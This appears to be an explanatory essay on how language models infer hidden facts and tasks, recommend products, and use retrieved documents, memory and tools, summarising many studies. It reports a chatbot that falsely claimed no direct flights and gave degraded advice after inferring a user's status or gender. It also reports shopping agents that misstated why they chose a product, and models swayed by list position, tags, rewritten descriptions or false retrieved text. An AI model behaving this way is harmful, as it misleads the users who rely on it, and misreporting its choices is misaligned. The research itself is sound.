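Other versions of the test required more examples or less familiar answers. A learner needs at least 122 tosses to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers trained models on single tosses, and the probabilities a model gave afterward showed which coin it had learned in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. Models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could also often write its definition, even for x + 883, which is unlikely to be in the training text. They struggled with more complicated functions, and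 Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable.

Later studies found similar effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and then called themselves risky when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models learned more from sources that other training examples had shown to be reliable.

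Sometimes a model generalises further than its examples justify. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that was trained on 19th-century names for birds and then generally behaved as if it were living in that century. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments with five models that the same mechanism can produce both correct generalisations and hallucinations, because it associates concepts whether or not one causes the other. For example, if every invented person from Lyon in the training data plays chess, a model may conclude that the next person from Lyon does too. The novel-fact tests are therefore good evidence that models combine scattered information, but they are not good evidence that models combine it soundly.

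### Working out the task from examples

A model can also infer which task to do. If a prompt contains a few example inputs with their outputs, the model can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Suppose the prompt shows that 2 becomes 4. The rule could be "add 2", "double" or "square", so 5 might become 7, 10 or 25. If the next example shows that 3 becomes 9, only "square" still fits, and the answer for 5 is 25. On the Bayesian account, the model behaves as though it gave each possible task t a probability and averaged over them:

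p(answer | question, examples) = Σₜ p(answer | question, t) × p(t | examples)

The weights supply the initial probabilities of the tasks, and the examples update them.

Garg's experiments with small transformers support this account in a simple setting. The networks received several studies' estimates of the same effect and had to give the best overall estimate. The ideal weight for study i is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), where σᵢ² is the study's error variance and τ² is how much the true effect varies between studies. The networks received σᵢ² but had to infer τ² from how much the estimates differed. The value of τ² matters because, with error variances of 0.1 and 1, the first study should get ten times the weight of the second if τ² is 0, but only 2.5 times if τ² is 0.5.

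On data like those in training, the networks' error was within 3% of that of an ideal calculation given τ². When Garg tested them on unfamiliar data, in which errors within studies mattered more than differences between studies, their error was 2.1 to 2.6 times that of the ideal calculation.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested large language models against a stricter requirement, the martingale property. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's average prediction must stay the same when it learns from further examples generated from its own predictions. A learner that gives a coin a 70% chance of heads shouldn't drift towards 80% on average after reading tosses it made up, because they contain no new information about the coin. In three experiments, they found violations of this property, and the models'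 uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires.

They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The result counts against the exact version of the account, but both sets of experiments are compatible with a looser version, in which models infer a hidden task approximately and with systematic errors.

### A model's estimate of its user

Language models may infer users' personal attributes in ordinary conversations too, and adjust their answers accordingly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences inside a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained probes to predict these attributes from the model's internal vectors. The probes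 were right 94% to 98% of the time.

Garg later tested a classifier that used only the frequency of words and letter sequences, with no language model, and it scored 92% to 98% on the same conversations. The prompts had asked for conversations that reflected the attribute, so the wording revealed it. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal estimate of the user. The same check supported a different claim, that models represent whether a statement is true. Probes trained on statements about which number is larger or smaller were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where a classifier that used only wording was no better than chance.

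In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues shifted the vectors towards one category or its opposite, such as older or younger, while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 then judged which answer belonged to which category and was right in 93% to 100% of cases. The model therefore contains vectors that adapt its answers to a type of user, but the test doesn't show how accurately the model estimates a real user's attributes by itself.

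Chen and colleagues had 19 people use a chatbot with a dashboard that displayed its estimates of their age, gender and education. After six turns, the estimates were right 78% of the time on average. All the participants had degrees, at least 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women, so a fixed guess of "adult woman with a college education" would have been right at least 82% of the time. The model could not have known who the participants were, but the comparison shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on the sample.

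Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Wrong or stereotyped estimates also affected the advice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and, after making the same change, got one that covered only eight days. Three participants found that they got more detailed answers with the gender set to male.

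The participant who had asked about the Maldives was a man who hadn't stated his gender. He kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had estimated his gender as female. He could correct the estimate because he could see it. With an ordinary chatbot, he would have had to work out what was wrong, unless it asked his gender.

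## Recommending products, films and other items from patterns

The chatbot that kept suggesting dresses to a man had no information about him except his messages. An online shop can recommend clothes without guessing a customer's gender, because it has records of what that customer and millions of others chose before.

### Predicting a rating from other people's ratings

Conventional recommenders rely mostly on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the choices of many. The data form a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all of the table is empty, and the recommender has to estimate the missing entries. Even the more frequent users of a commercial site may have viewed or selected well under 1% of its items, according to *Predictive accuracy of recommender algorithms* (2024).

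Since 2006, many recommenders have done this by matrix factorisation. *UserReg* (2021) describes a common version:

r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here r̂ᵤᵢ is the predicted rating of item i by user u, and μ is the average of all ratings. The offset bᵤ is positive for people who rate generously and negative for people who rate harshly. Likewise, bᵢ is positive for items that most people like and negative for items that most people dislike. The vectors pᵤ and qᵢ are short lists of numbers that describe the user's tastes and the item's properties. Their product is found by multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding the results. It is large when the vectors point in the same direction. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) interprets this as the item having the properties that the user prefers.

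Suppose the average rating is 3.5 stars, and Mira rates films 0.3 stars higher than most people. Her taste vector is (0.9, −0.5). Film A, a much-loved drama, has the vector (−0.4, 0.8), so its taste product is 0.9 × (−0.4) + (−0.5) × 0.8 = −0.76. Film B, a less popular space comedy, has the vector (0.8, −0.3) and a taste product of 0.72 + 0.15 = 0.87.

| | Average | Mira's offset | Film's offset | Taste product | Prediction |
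|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 3.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.76 | 3.44 |
| Film B | 3.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.87 | 4.47 |

The recommender suggests film B, although most people prefer film A.

Training adjusts the numbers in the vectors to bring the predictions as close as possible to the known ratings. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) used a method that holds the films' vectors fixed while solving for the users' vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats. The software is given only the ratings, not the fact that film A is a drama, and the numbers in a vector need not correspond to any genre.

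Still, the program computed the 4.47 rather than looking it up, because Mira has never rated film B. It used correlations between people's ratings, without any information about what happens in either film. This is a problem for new films. With no ratings, a film's offset and vector normally stay at zero, so the program predicts that Mira will rate every new film 3.8. Engineers call this the cold-start problem.

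### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can recommend items from a description. If someone asks for a slow, sad science fiction film without violence, the model names titles it learned in training. It needs no ratings, but it can't name anything released later, and it may invent titles.

A language model can also rerank a list. A conventional recommender picks perhaps a hundred candidates, and the language model orders them to suit the request. *Improving Conversational Recommendation with Contextual Adaptation of External Recommenders and LLM-based Reranking* (2025) combines the two systems in this way. Because the list is in the context, the model can recommend items that were not in its training data.

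Developers can also train a model to generate codes for items instead of their names. A code is a short series of tokens. Three tokens with 256 possible values each are enough for about 16.8 million items. Software usually derives the code from an item's content, so that similar items get similar codes. The model reads a user's history as a series of codes and predicts the next one, much as it would predict the next word. *PushDualGen* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, to generate both a video's code and the text of a phone notification advertising the video.

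The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has tested several such systems on its users. In a trial on 1% of its main traffic, *OneRec* (2025) increased total watch time by 1.68% compared with the existing pipeline of separate retrieval and ranking stages. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) separates two sources of a later gain. The generative model alone kept people in the main app only 0.01% longer than the old pipeline, which is practically a tie. When a separate reward model chose among its suggestions, the gain was 0.54%, and in the Lite version of the app it was 1.24%. (Kuaishou counts even 0.1% as statistically significant.)

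*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) gave the model extra output stages for goals such as watch time and sharing. On Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, usage time rose by 0.37% compared with ordinary OneRec. *OneLoc* (2025), a version for local services, had the largest reported effects. In a one-week test, it increased the value of sales by 21.0% and the number of orders by 17.9%.

### Conversations without the names or the descriptions

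Conversations about films contain both kinds of evidence: the names of films someone liked and a description of what they want. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested which kind language models used. The researchers took conversations from Reddit and from two sets of dialogues written by paid workers, and had models list films for the person asking. They measured recall@5, the share of cases in which a model's first five suggestions included the film that someone in the conversation had recommended. Scores on this measure are low because a model can suggest an excellent film that nobody in the conversation recommended.

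Recall@5 fell by more than 60% on average when the researchers kept only the film names, but by less than 10% on average for OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when they deleted only the names. Replacing the names with those of random films had a similarly small effect.

They also compared GPT-4 with conventional systems that they had trained on the same reduced conversations:

| Source of conversations | GPT-4, names only | Collaborative filter, names only | GPT-4, names removed | Trained conversational recommender, names removed |
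|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSPIRED (paid workers) | 5.2% | 8.7% | 12.8% | 8.7% |
| ReDIAL (paid workers) | 6.9% | 8.8% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 2.8% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 was worse than a collaborative filter at recommending items from patterns in users' preferences, except on data from Reddit, where nearly 13,000 films appeared as answers no more than three times, leaving the filter little to learn from. *Collaborative Retrieval for Large Language Model-based Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) addressed this weakness by giving commercial models collaborative-filtering information relevant to the conversation.

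The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones may use names and descriptions differently. The result shows that these models did more than compute "people who liked A also liked B", but not that they reasoned about the request. A model could have learned which titles usually come up in reply to common requests such as "a thriller with a twist", even though the Reddit test conversations dated from December 2022, after the stated end of GPT-4's main training data.

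He and colleagues also found that earlier tests counted films already mentioned in the conversation as correct answers, so a program that only repeated those films outscored most of the earlier systems. They removed these films before running their comparison.

### How much of MovieLens the models remember

MovieLens-1M, a standard test set for recommenders, contains about a million ratings of roughly 3,900 films by 6,040 people. It has been public for two decades, so a language model's training data may include the answers. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites an earlier test that measured memorisation rates of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for the largest version of Llama 3.1.

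How much those figures matter depends on which part of the data a model remembers. Film titles and genres are all over the web and don't reveal what any user watched. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) tested several ways of extracting MovieLens data from Llama models. Automatically improved prompts recovered a fair amount of text about the films but failed on the numerical fields. Probes likewise found strong signals for the text, but not for the users or their ratings.

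*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) tested whether models had memorized users' viewing histories. The researchers showed each model all but the last film in a user's record and asked it to name the last one. An 8-billion-weight Llama was right about 0.03% of the time, Mistral 0.18%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b 0.22%. A random guess among 3,900 films would also be right about 0.03% of the time, and some of the other correct answers could be good predictions rather than memories. GPT-4 wasn't tested and might remember more. Still, recall of individual users' histories seems unlikely to explain much of what the tested models can do.

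### A correlation replayed, or a reason applied

On the view that a recommendation only replays a correlation, the model has learned which things tend to go together, in sales records or web pages, and repeats the pattern when part of it appears in a prompt. This doesn't require the model to remember any particular user.

The clearest evidence for this comes from models trained on purchase histories. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) used Amazon reviews of sports goods, toys and beauty products to count how many of a model's top five recommendations had directly followed one of the user's items in another user's training history. If another customer bought a racket and then a can of balls, recommending balls to a racket owner would count. The main result, as summarised in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026), is that much of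 the gain from using language models came when the correct item was a direct successor of this kind.

That looks like replay, but the measure often can't distinguish replay from reasoning. People buy balls after rackets because they need balls to play, and a model that had worked this out would often give the same recommendation as one that had only counted purchases.

A preference for popular films is ambiguous for a similar reason. He et al. found that the most popular film in the ReDIAL answers made up about 2% of them, but that GPT-4 named the films it recommended most, such as *The Shawshank Redemption*, about 5% of the time. On Reddit, the figures were under 0.3% and about 1.5%. GPT-4 favoured much the same films in both datasets, which suggests that the preference came from its training text and not from the conversations. But if a request is vague, a film that most people like is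 a sensible suggestion. In terms of Bayes' rule, popularity supplies the prior odds, and the mistake is failing to update them when the request gives a reason to.

Brands can have a similar effect. Latent Space, an AI engineering publication, surveyed the products that leading models recommend and found that in 28 of 161 categories, every model had the same dominant first choice. Claude models tended to recommend Anthropic's coding agent and OpenAI's models tended to recommend OpenAI's, although some GPT models recommended Claude. The cause is unclear, but it could be the training text, later training, or the quality of the products.

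The other side in this dispute points to requests that no record covers. For example, a man with a bad back might ask for a tent when the catalogue includes a model that went on sale that morning. A popular tent would be the wrong answer if it were too low to stand up in. To recommend the new model for a good reason, a system has to infer from the bad back that he won't want to crouch, and then use the height given in the description. This is inference in the same sense as working out a birth year from a memory of the moon landing.

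Customer satisfaction with the tent, like sales or watch time, can show whether a recommendation was useful but not which of these accounts is correct. Mira may love film B even though the program that suggested it had no information about its plot, and Kuaishou's users watch for longer whichever account is correct. To find out how a system arrives at its recommendations, researchers have to change something that matters under one account but not the other.

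### Shuffling the shelf

The order of a list is a good thing to vary in an experiment, because a product's position is no reason to prefer it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock shop that displays eight real products in two rows of four, from categories such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. In each trial, the researchers shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" at random. An AI agent then looked at the page and bought one product.

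They described the choices with a formula of the same form as softmax, in which each feature raises or lowers a product's score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the tag "Overall Pick" added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of the product being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.9. For example, the tag would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3%.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
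|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models also favoured lower prices and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would, but position mattered a lot too. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving a product from the second row to the first made up for roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only about a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, and telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced it.

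Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview in a later poster from the same project. They still report position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large bonus for the platform's own pick. The poster gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to say whether the newer models do better.

Other recent work suggests that for some models, position matters mainly when the options are nearly equal. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent chose the first product it was shown in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when there was little else to go on. The researchers also calculated how large a price increase the first position could offset. It was at most 3.2% for the price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two small models, Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B. A shopper loses very little by taking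 the first of two nearly equal kettles, but one who pays 80% more for the same kettle because it was shown first is hardly comparing them.

Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The models looked at more listings than people do, and were least likely to inspect those in the middle. A listing's position affected the final choice mainly when the models used low reasoning effort. Because the same model's sensitivity to position can vary with its settings, a single figure for "AI shoppers" isn't very informative.

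Position effects, where a model's choice depends on the order in which the options are listed, are evidence that something other than reasons influences the choice. They don't particularly support the idea that the model is repeating a learned correlation, since reordering the options wouldn't change a link between two products any more than it would change a reason.

The wording of a product description also affects what models buy. Allouah and colleagues told a second model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the cases showed no significant change, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. The new text may have mentioned real advantages that the old one left out, or it may just have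 sounded more like the descriptions of good products.

### Items with no history

Two tests at Kuaishou found larger gains for new items, for which a system that could only replay an item's history would be useless. *DAS* (2025) added content-based codes to the company's advertising system and raised its main revenue measure by 3.48% overall and by 8.98% in cold-start situations. *Stop Treating Collisions Equally* (2026) improved the codes for shopping videos. Completed orders rose by 0.21% overall and by 6.42% for videos that had fewer than 100 views in their first 48 hours.

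Large percentage gains are easier to reach from a small base, and in both tests conventional models also used the codes and improved. Still, the tests show that a recommender can apply patterns to items it has no record of. A new video gets a code similar to those of familiar videos, so the model treats it similarly. This is like giving film B a taste vector based on its trailer. It goes beyond replaying past records, but nobody has stated a need, and the system has no reason that it could apply to the new video.

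Reranking by a language model would be a better test, because the model can read both the request and the description of an unfamiliar item. The film experiments don't isolate unfamiliar items, since a conversation from December 2022 can be new to a model even when the films in it are decades old.

### Needs that rule out the usual choice

In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues also gave the agents requirements that only one of the eight products met, such as a fitness watch for at most $25, a pink mousepad or a phone case from Otterbox. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models never failed. Claude Sonnet 4 got the colour wrong in 3.8% of trials but made no mistakes on budget or brand. Without such instructions, agents often concentrated their purchases on the same few products, so a stated requirement can override these defaults. But meeting such a requirement doesn't take much inference,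 since an online shop's filter menu can also find a watch for at most $25.

In another test, the eight products were identical except that one had a slightly better rating or a lower price, so agents couldn't rely on popularity or brand. Choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. When one rating was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose that product in 71.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. When one product was 1% cheaper, the failure rates were 25.8% for GPT-4o, 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some agents noticed the cheapest product but said they had chosen the "standard" price. The researchers report that agents have since improved at tasks like these, where one choice is clearly best.

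Researchers also created a milder conflict by telling the agents to ignore position and put price first. This instruction made the agents much more sensitive to price and much less influenced by the platform's "Overall Pick" endorsement, although position still had some effect.

None of these experiments combined unfamiliar items, a shuffled list and a need that can be matched to the right item only through an intermediate step. Such a test could use ten invented hotels, with the best-reviewed one beside a tram depot. Half the requests would come from a light sleeper and half from someone who has to catch the first tram at five in the morning. If a model recommended the depot hotel to the early riser and a different one to the light sleeper, whatever the order of the list, neither popularity nor position could explain the difference. A learned association between trams and noise might explain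 part of it, so the test would also need requests that depend on less familiar connections.

Tools exist that could test whether an agent can work out from a customer's situation which product would suit them. ABxLab, a program from MIT Media Lab, alters a real website before an agent reads it. Researchers there have used it to test 17 agents in over 80,000 shopping experiments, varying prices, ratings and psychological nudges. These experiments measured how strongly each factor affects an agent's choice, but they didn't test whether the agent can match a product to a customer's situation.

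## Retrieval that adds documents and memories to the prompt

A shopping assistant recommending a tent to a customer with a bad back needs to know the tent's height. The customer probably won't mention it, and the model's weights can't contain it if the tent went on sale this morning. Developers usually solve this problem with retrieval, in which software fetches documents or saved notes and adds them to the model's context.

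### Retrieve, then read

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described a design that many later systems follow. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each one into a vector. When someone asks a question, a second network turns the question into a vector, and software finds the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with it. The system then joins each of these passages to the question and gives the combined text to a language model, which writes the answer.

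The probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and z runs over the fetched passages. The weight p(z | x) is the softmax of the vector products. The other factor, p(y | x, z), is the probability that the model gives answer y when passage z is in its context.

Suppose a guest asks when the hotel bar closes, and the software fetches a current brochure and an old review. If the brochure's vector product is 0.85 higher than the review's, the brochure gets a weight of 0.7 and the review gets 0.3. The model gives "11 p.m." a probability of 0.9 with the brochure in its context and 0.2 with the review. The overall probability of "11 p.m." is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

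In this scheme, the model processes each passage separately. Many later systems instead put all the passages into one context, so they don't calculate the sum, and the network itself determines how much each passage counts.

Lewis and colleagues showed how much the system's answers depend on the documents by swapping one copy of Wikipedia for another without changing the model's weights. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked who held each one. With the 2016 copy, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year didn't match, it was right only 12% of the time in one case and 4% in the other.

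*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) writes text generation as y = f(x) and describes retrieval as a way of enriching the input x. This is compatible with the formal reading of a language model as an input-output function. An answer can contain a fact that is in neither the user's prompt nor the model's weights if a retrieved passage adds that fact to the context.

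### Who decides what to fetch

In this design, the developers choose the collection and the number of passages, the user writes the question, and the retriever ranks the passages. All of this happens before the model's first forward pass, so the model can't skip the search, reword the query or request another passage. The system as a whole uses far more information than the user's prompt contains, but the model still passively turns the input it is given into output.

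Lewis and colleagues trained the language model together with the network that encodes questions, so that the network learned to find passages that led to correct answers. The software still followed a fixed rule of running one search for every question, unlike systems in which the model writes its own queries.

### Notes from earlier conversations

Saved memory in chat products uses the same mechanism. The product stores notes about the user outside the model's weights and adds them to the prompt. Lin points out that calling a language model "stateless" should mean only that its weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

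Developers differ in how they create the notes. OpenAI says in a 2026 post that ChatGPT originally saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 the company added a background process it calls dreaming, which curates memories from the chat history. Claude's earlier memory feature extracted details after each chat and kept them as a running summary, according to a guide from Syracuse University. Anthropic says that Claude now saves separate topics during the chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take this into account in the next conversation.

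A system of this kind is a machine with state. If each conversation consists of a single message, two rules describe it:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, xₜ)

yₜ = G(mₜ, xₜ)

Here mₜ stands for the notes the product holds when message xₜ arrives, and yₜ is the reply. U updates the notes, and G selects the relevant ones, places them in the context and runs the network. (Sampling adds chance to the reply, and a background process like dreaming can also change the notes between messages.)

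OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives an example in which a user once said that they like Thai food and later asks, "What should I have for lunch?" If the user asks this on Monday, before mentioning Thai food, the model might suggest a sandwich. If they ask again on Friday, after mentioning it, the model might suggest a green curry. The weights haven't changed, but the context now includes a note about Thai food. Sampling can also produce different replies to the same prompt, but a note changes the probabilities the software samples from.

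The formal reading still holds if the notes count as input, but users can't always tell what the notes contain. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may not delete a separate memory created from it.

The notes can also be incomplete or out of date. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own measurements, in which ChatGPT's factual recall from memory rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. OpenAI also says that saved memories tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time, as the note about Singapore would in August.

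### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A retrieved document may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights alone. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works. In the first test, a false sentence came before each question, such as one naming the wrong director. In the second, the model gave its own answer, then received the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

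| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The first column may look worse than it is, because the models often didn't know the correct answer. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But GPT-5.5 was just as compliant when it knew the answer. In another version of the test, the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer, and it still accepted the false sentence for 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right.

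It can be sensible for a model to defer to documents. A model that always relied on its weights over documents couldn't use a web page reporting that a hotel has closed, and it would have failed the test with the world leaders.

Once the models had stated their own answers, most switched to the false answer less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. GPT-5.5 switched 71% of the time for subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 95% of the time for those with the least-viewed. Popularity may matter less for other kinds of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which also covers facts that change over time or are in dispute, reports a more consistent predictor than popularity of whether a document changes a model's answer.

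An instruction to ignore the document doesn't always work as well as the last column suggests. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used questions with more than one defensible answer, such as what caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. If a model consistently answered boulders from an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction would be Mars's gravity, and an implausible one would be a dance party. GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge with a passage in its context. It scored 89.2 when the passage agreed with its own answer, 33.7 when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8 when the contradiction was implausible.

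Several differences could explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse at this than GPT-5.5 did in Jeripity Venkata's test. Sun and colleagues used whole passages instead of single sentences, and contested questions instead of settled ones. Switching to Mars's gravity disobeys the instruction but isn't necessarily a mistake about Phobos.

The models' own knowledge also affected answers when it wasn't supposed to. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its knowledge. Such contradictions made little difference when a model only had to extract a sentence from the passage, which suggests that models don't answer every question by extraction.

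### Passages that do not contain the answer

A retriever always returns the nearest passages, even if none of them is useful. In the original system, the model could also answer from its weights. When no fetched passage contained the answer, it was still right 11.8% of the time on a standard set of questions, where a program that only extracts answers from passages would have scored zero.

A model can also score zero because of its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small Llama model that was told to answer only from the supplied text and otherwise to reply that it did not have enough information. Given three irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. When it was given no passages and allowed to use what it had learned in training, it was right 83.7% of the time. With ordinary retrieval, accuracy fell to 77.6% because the software sometimes fetched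 the wrong passages. For instance, the model could state that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it declined to answer when the retrieved text didn't mention the team. The test used only 37 different questions about well-known subjects, so it provides little evidence about questions where a model needs the documents.

Irrelevant text can also do harm without such an instruction. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, found that documents without the answer reduced scores by 30–40% relative to no documents. After training on examples that included irrelevant documents, the drop was only 10%, so the weakness depends partly on training. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, suggest that Qwen3-8B's score on hard science questions fell from 44.9% to 39.9%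 when it had tools because retrieval overrode correct knowledge. However, *MUDDLE* (2026) cites work in which some off-topic documents helped.

### Copying or reading

Reading a passage involves checking whether it applies to the question, as well as finding a possible answer in it. A model that only copied would skip that check and repeat something that looked like an answer.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can separate the two. Some questions ask for the minimum wage in a US state on a certain date, such as California on 1 January 2015. One misleading passage truthfully gives the figure for 2016, and another falsely gives that same figure for 2015. Since both passages contain the same wrong answer, a model that only copies from the passage should give that answer equally often with either one.

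The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion weights on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly without a passage. A true passage about the wrong year, place or entity misled them 29.3% of the time, and a false passage 75.4%. OLMo-2-13B behaved much as if it were copying from the passage, with rates of 72.8% and 76.7%. The other five averaged 20.6% and 75.1%, so the subject of the passage evidently affected their answers to some extent.

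The six models did even better when they had the correct passage as well as the one about the wrong year, place or entity. They chose the correct answer 98.8% of the time, even though the context contained both answers. When they had the correct passage and the false one, they chose the false answer 3.9% of the time if the correct passage came first and 38.1% of the time if the false passage did. Order also mattered for the products in the mock shop.

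The models were also misled by some passages that they could recognise as inapplicable. When Wang and colleagues asked them separately whether the true but misleading passages applied to the question, they correctly said no in 62.4% of cases. On questions where a model had recognised the mismatch, it still chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to decline, halved such errors but reduced correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models mostly declined. The models had to reply with a single letter and no written reasoning. Larger models, or models that reason first, might do better. Saved memories can mislead in the same way, since the note about Singapore will still be true after July but will describe the wrong month.

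Copying and reading seem to depend on partly different components of the network. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put the sentence "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the score of "Berlin" by 2.3, which divides its odds by ten relative to any token whose score stays the same. Some attention heads copied words from the irrelevant sentence to the position where the model predicts the answer. Other heads, which attend to text that could answer the question, mostly did not attend to the irrelevant sentence.

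Kukreja and colleagues then identified about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, that attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking those heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks, and the models kept most of the benefit of relevant text. These were older models without chat training, so the division between heads may be different in current products.

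Even a word-for-word match between an answer and a passage doesn't prove that the model copied it. Lewis and colleagues also built a version of their system that reweights the passages for each token. When it wrote about Ernest Hemingway, the passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had a high weight as the title began, but the weights evened out after the first token. When the researchers gave the language model the opening "The Sun" without any passages, it completed the title from its parameters.

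## Tool calls and searches that the model starts itself

With fixed retrieval, software searches before the model's first forward pass. A tool call instead starts with the model, which writes a request in an agreed format, such as a query between two search tags. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model can then answer or write another request.

### One question, three searches

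*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a small open model trained to search this way and includes some of its transcripts. One question was where the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born.

The model wrote that it needed to find out where this singer was born, then put the query "Curious fragrance information" between search tags. The harness checks the text for a closing tag as the model writes. When the tag appeared, the harness paused the model, ran the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pasted the results into the context. According to one passage, the perfume was by Britney Spears.

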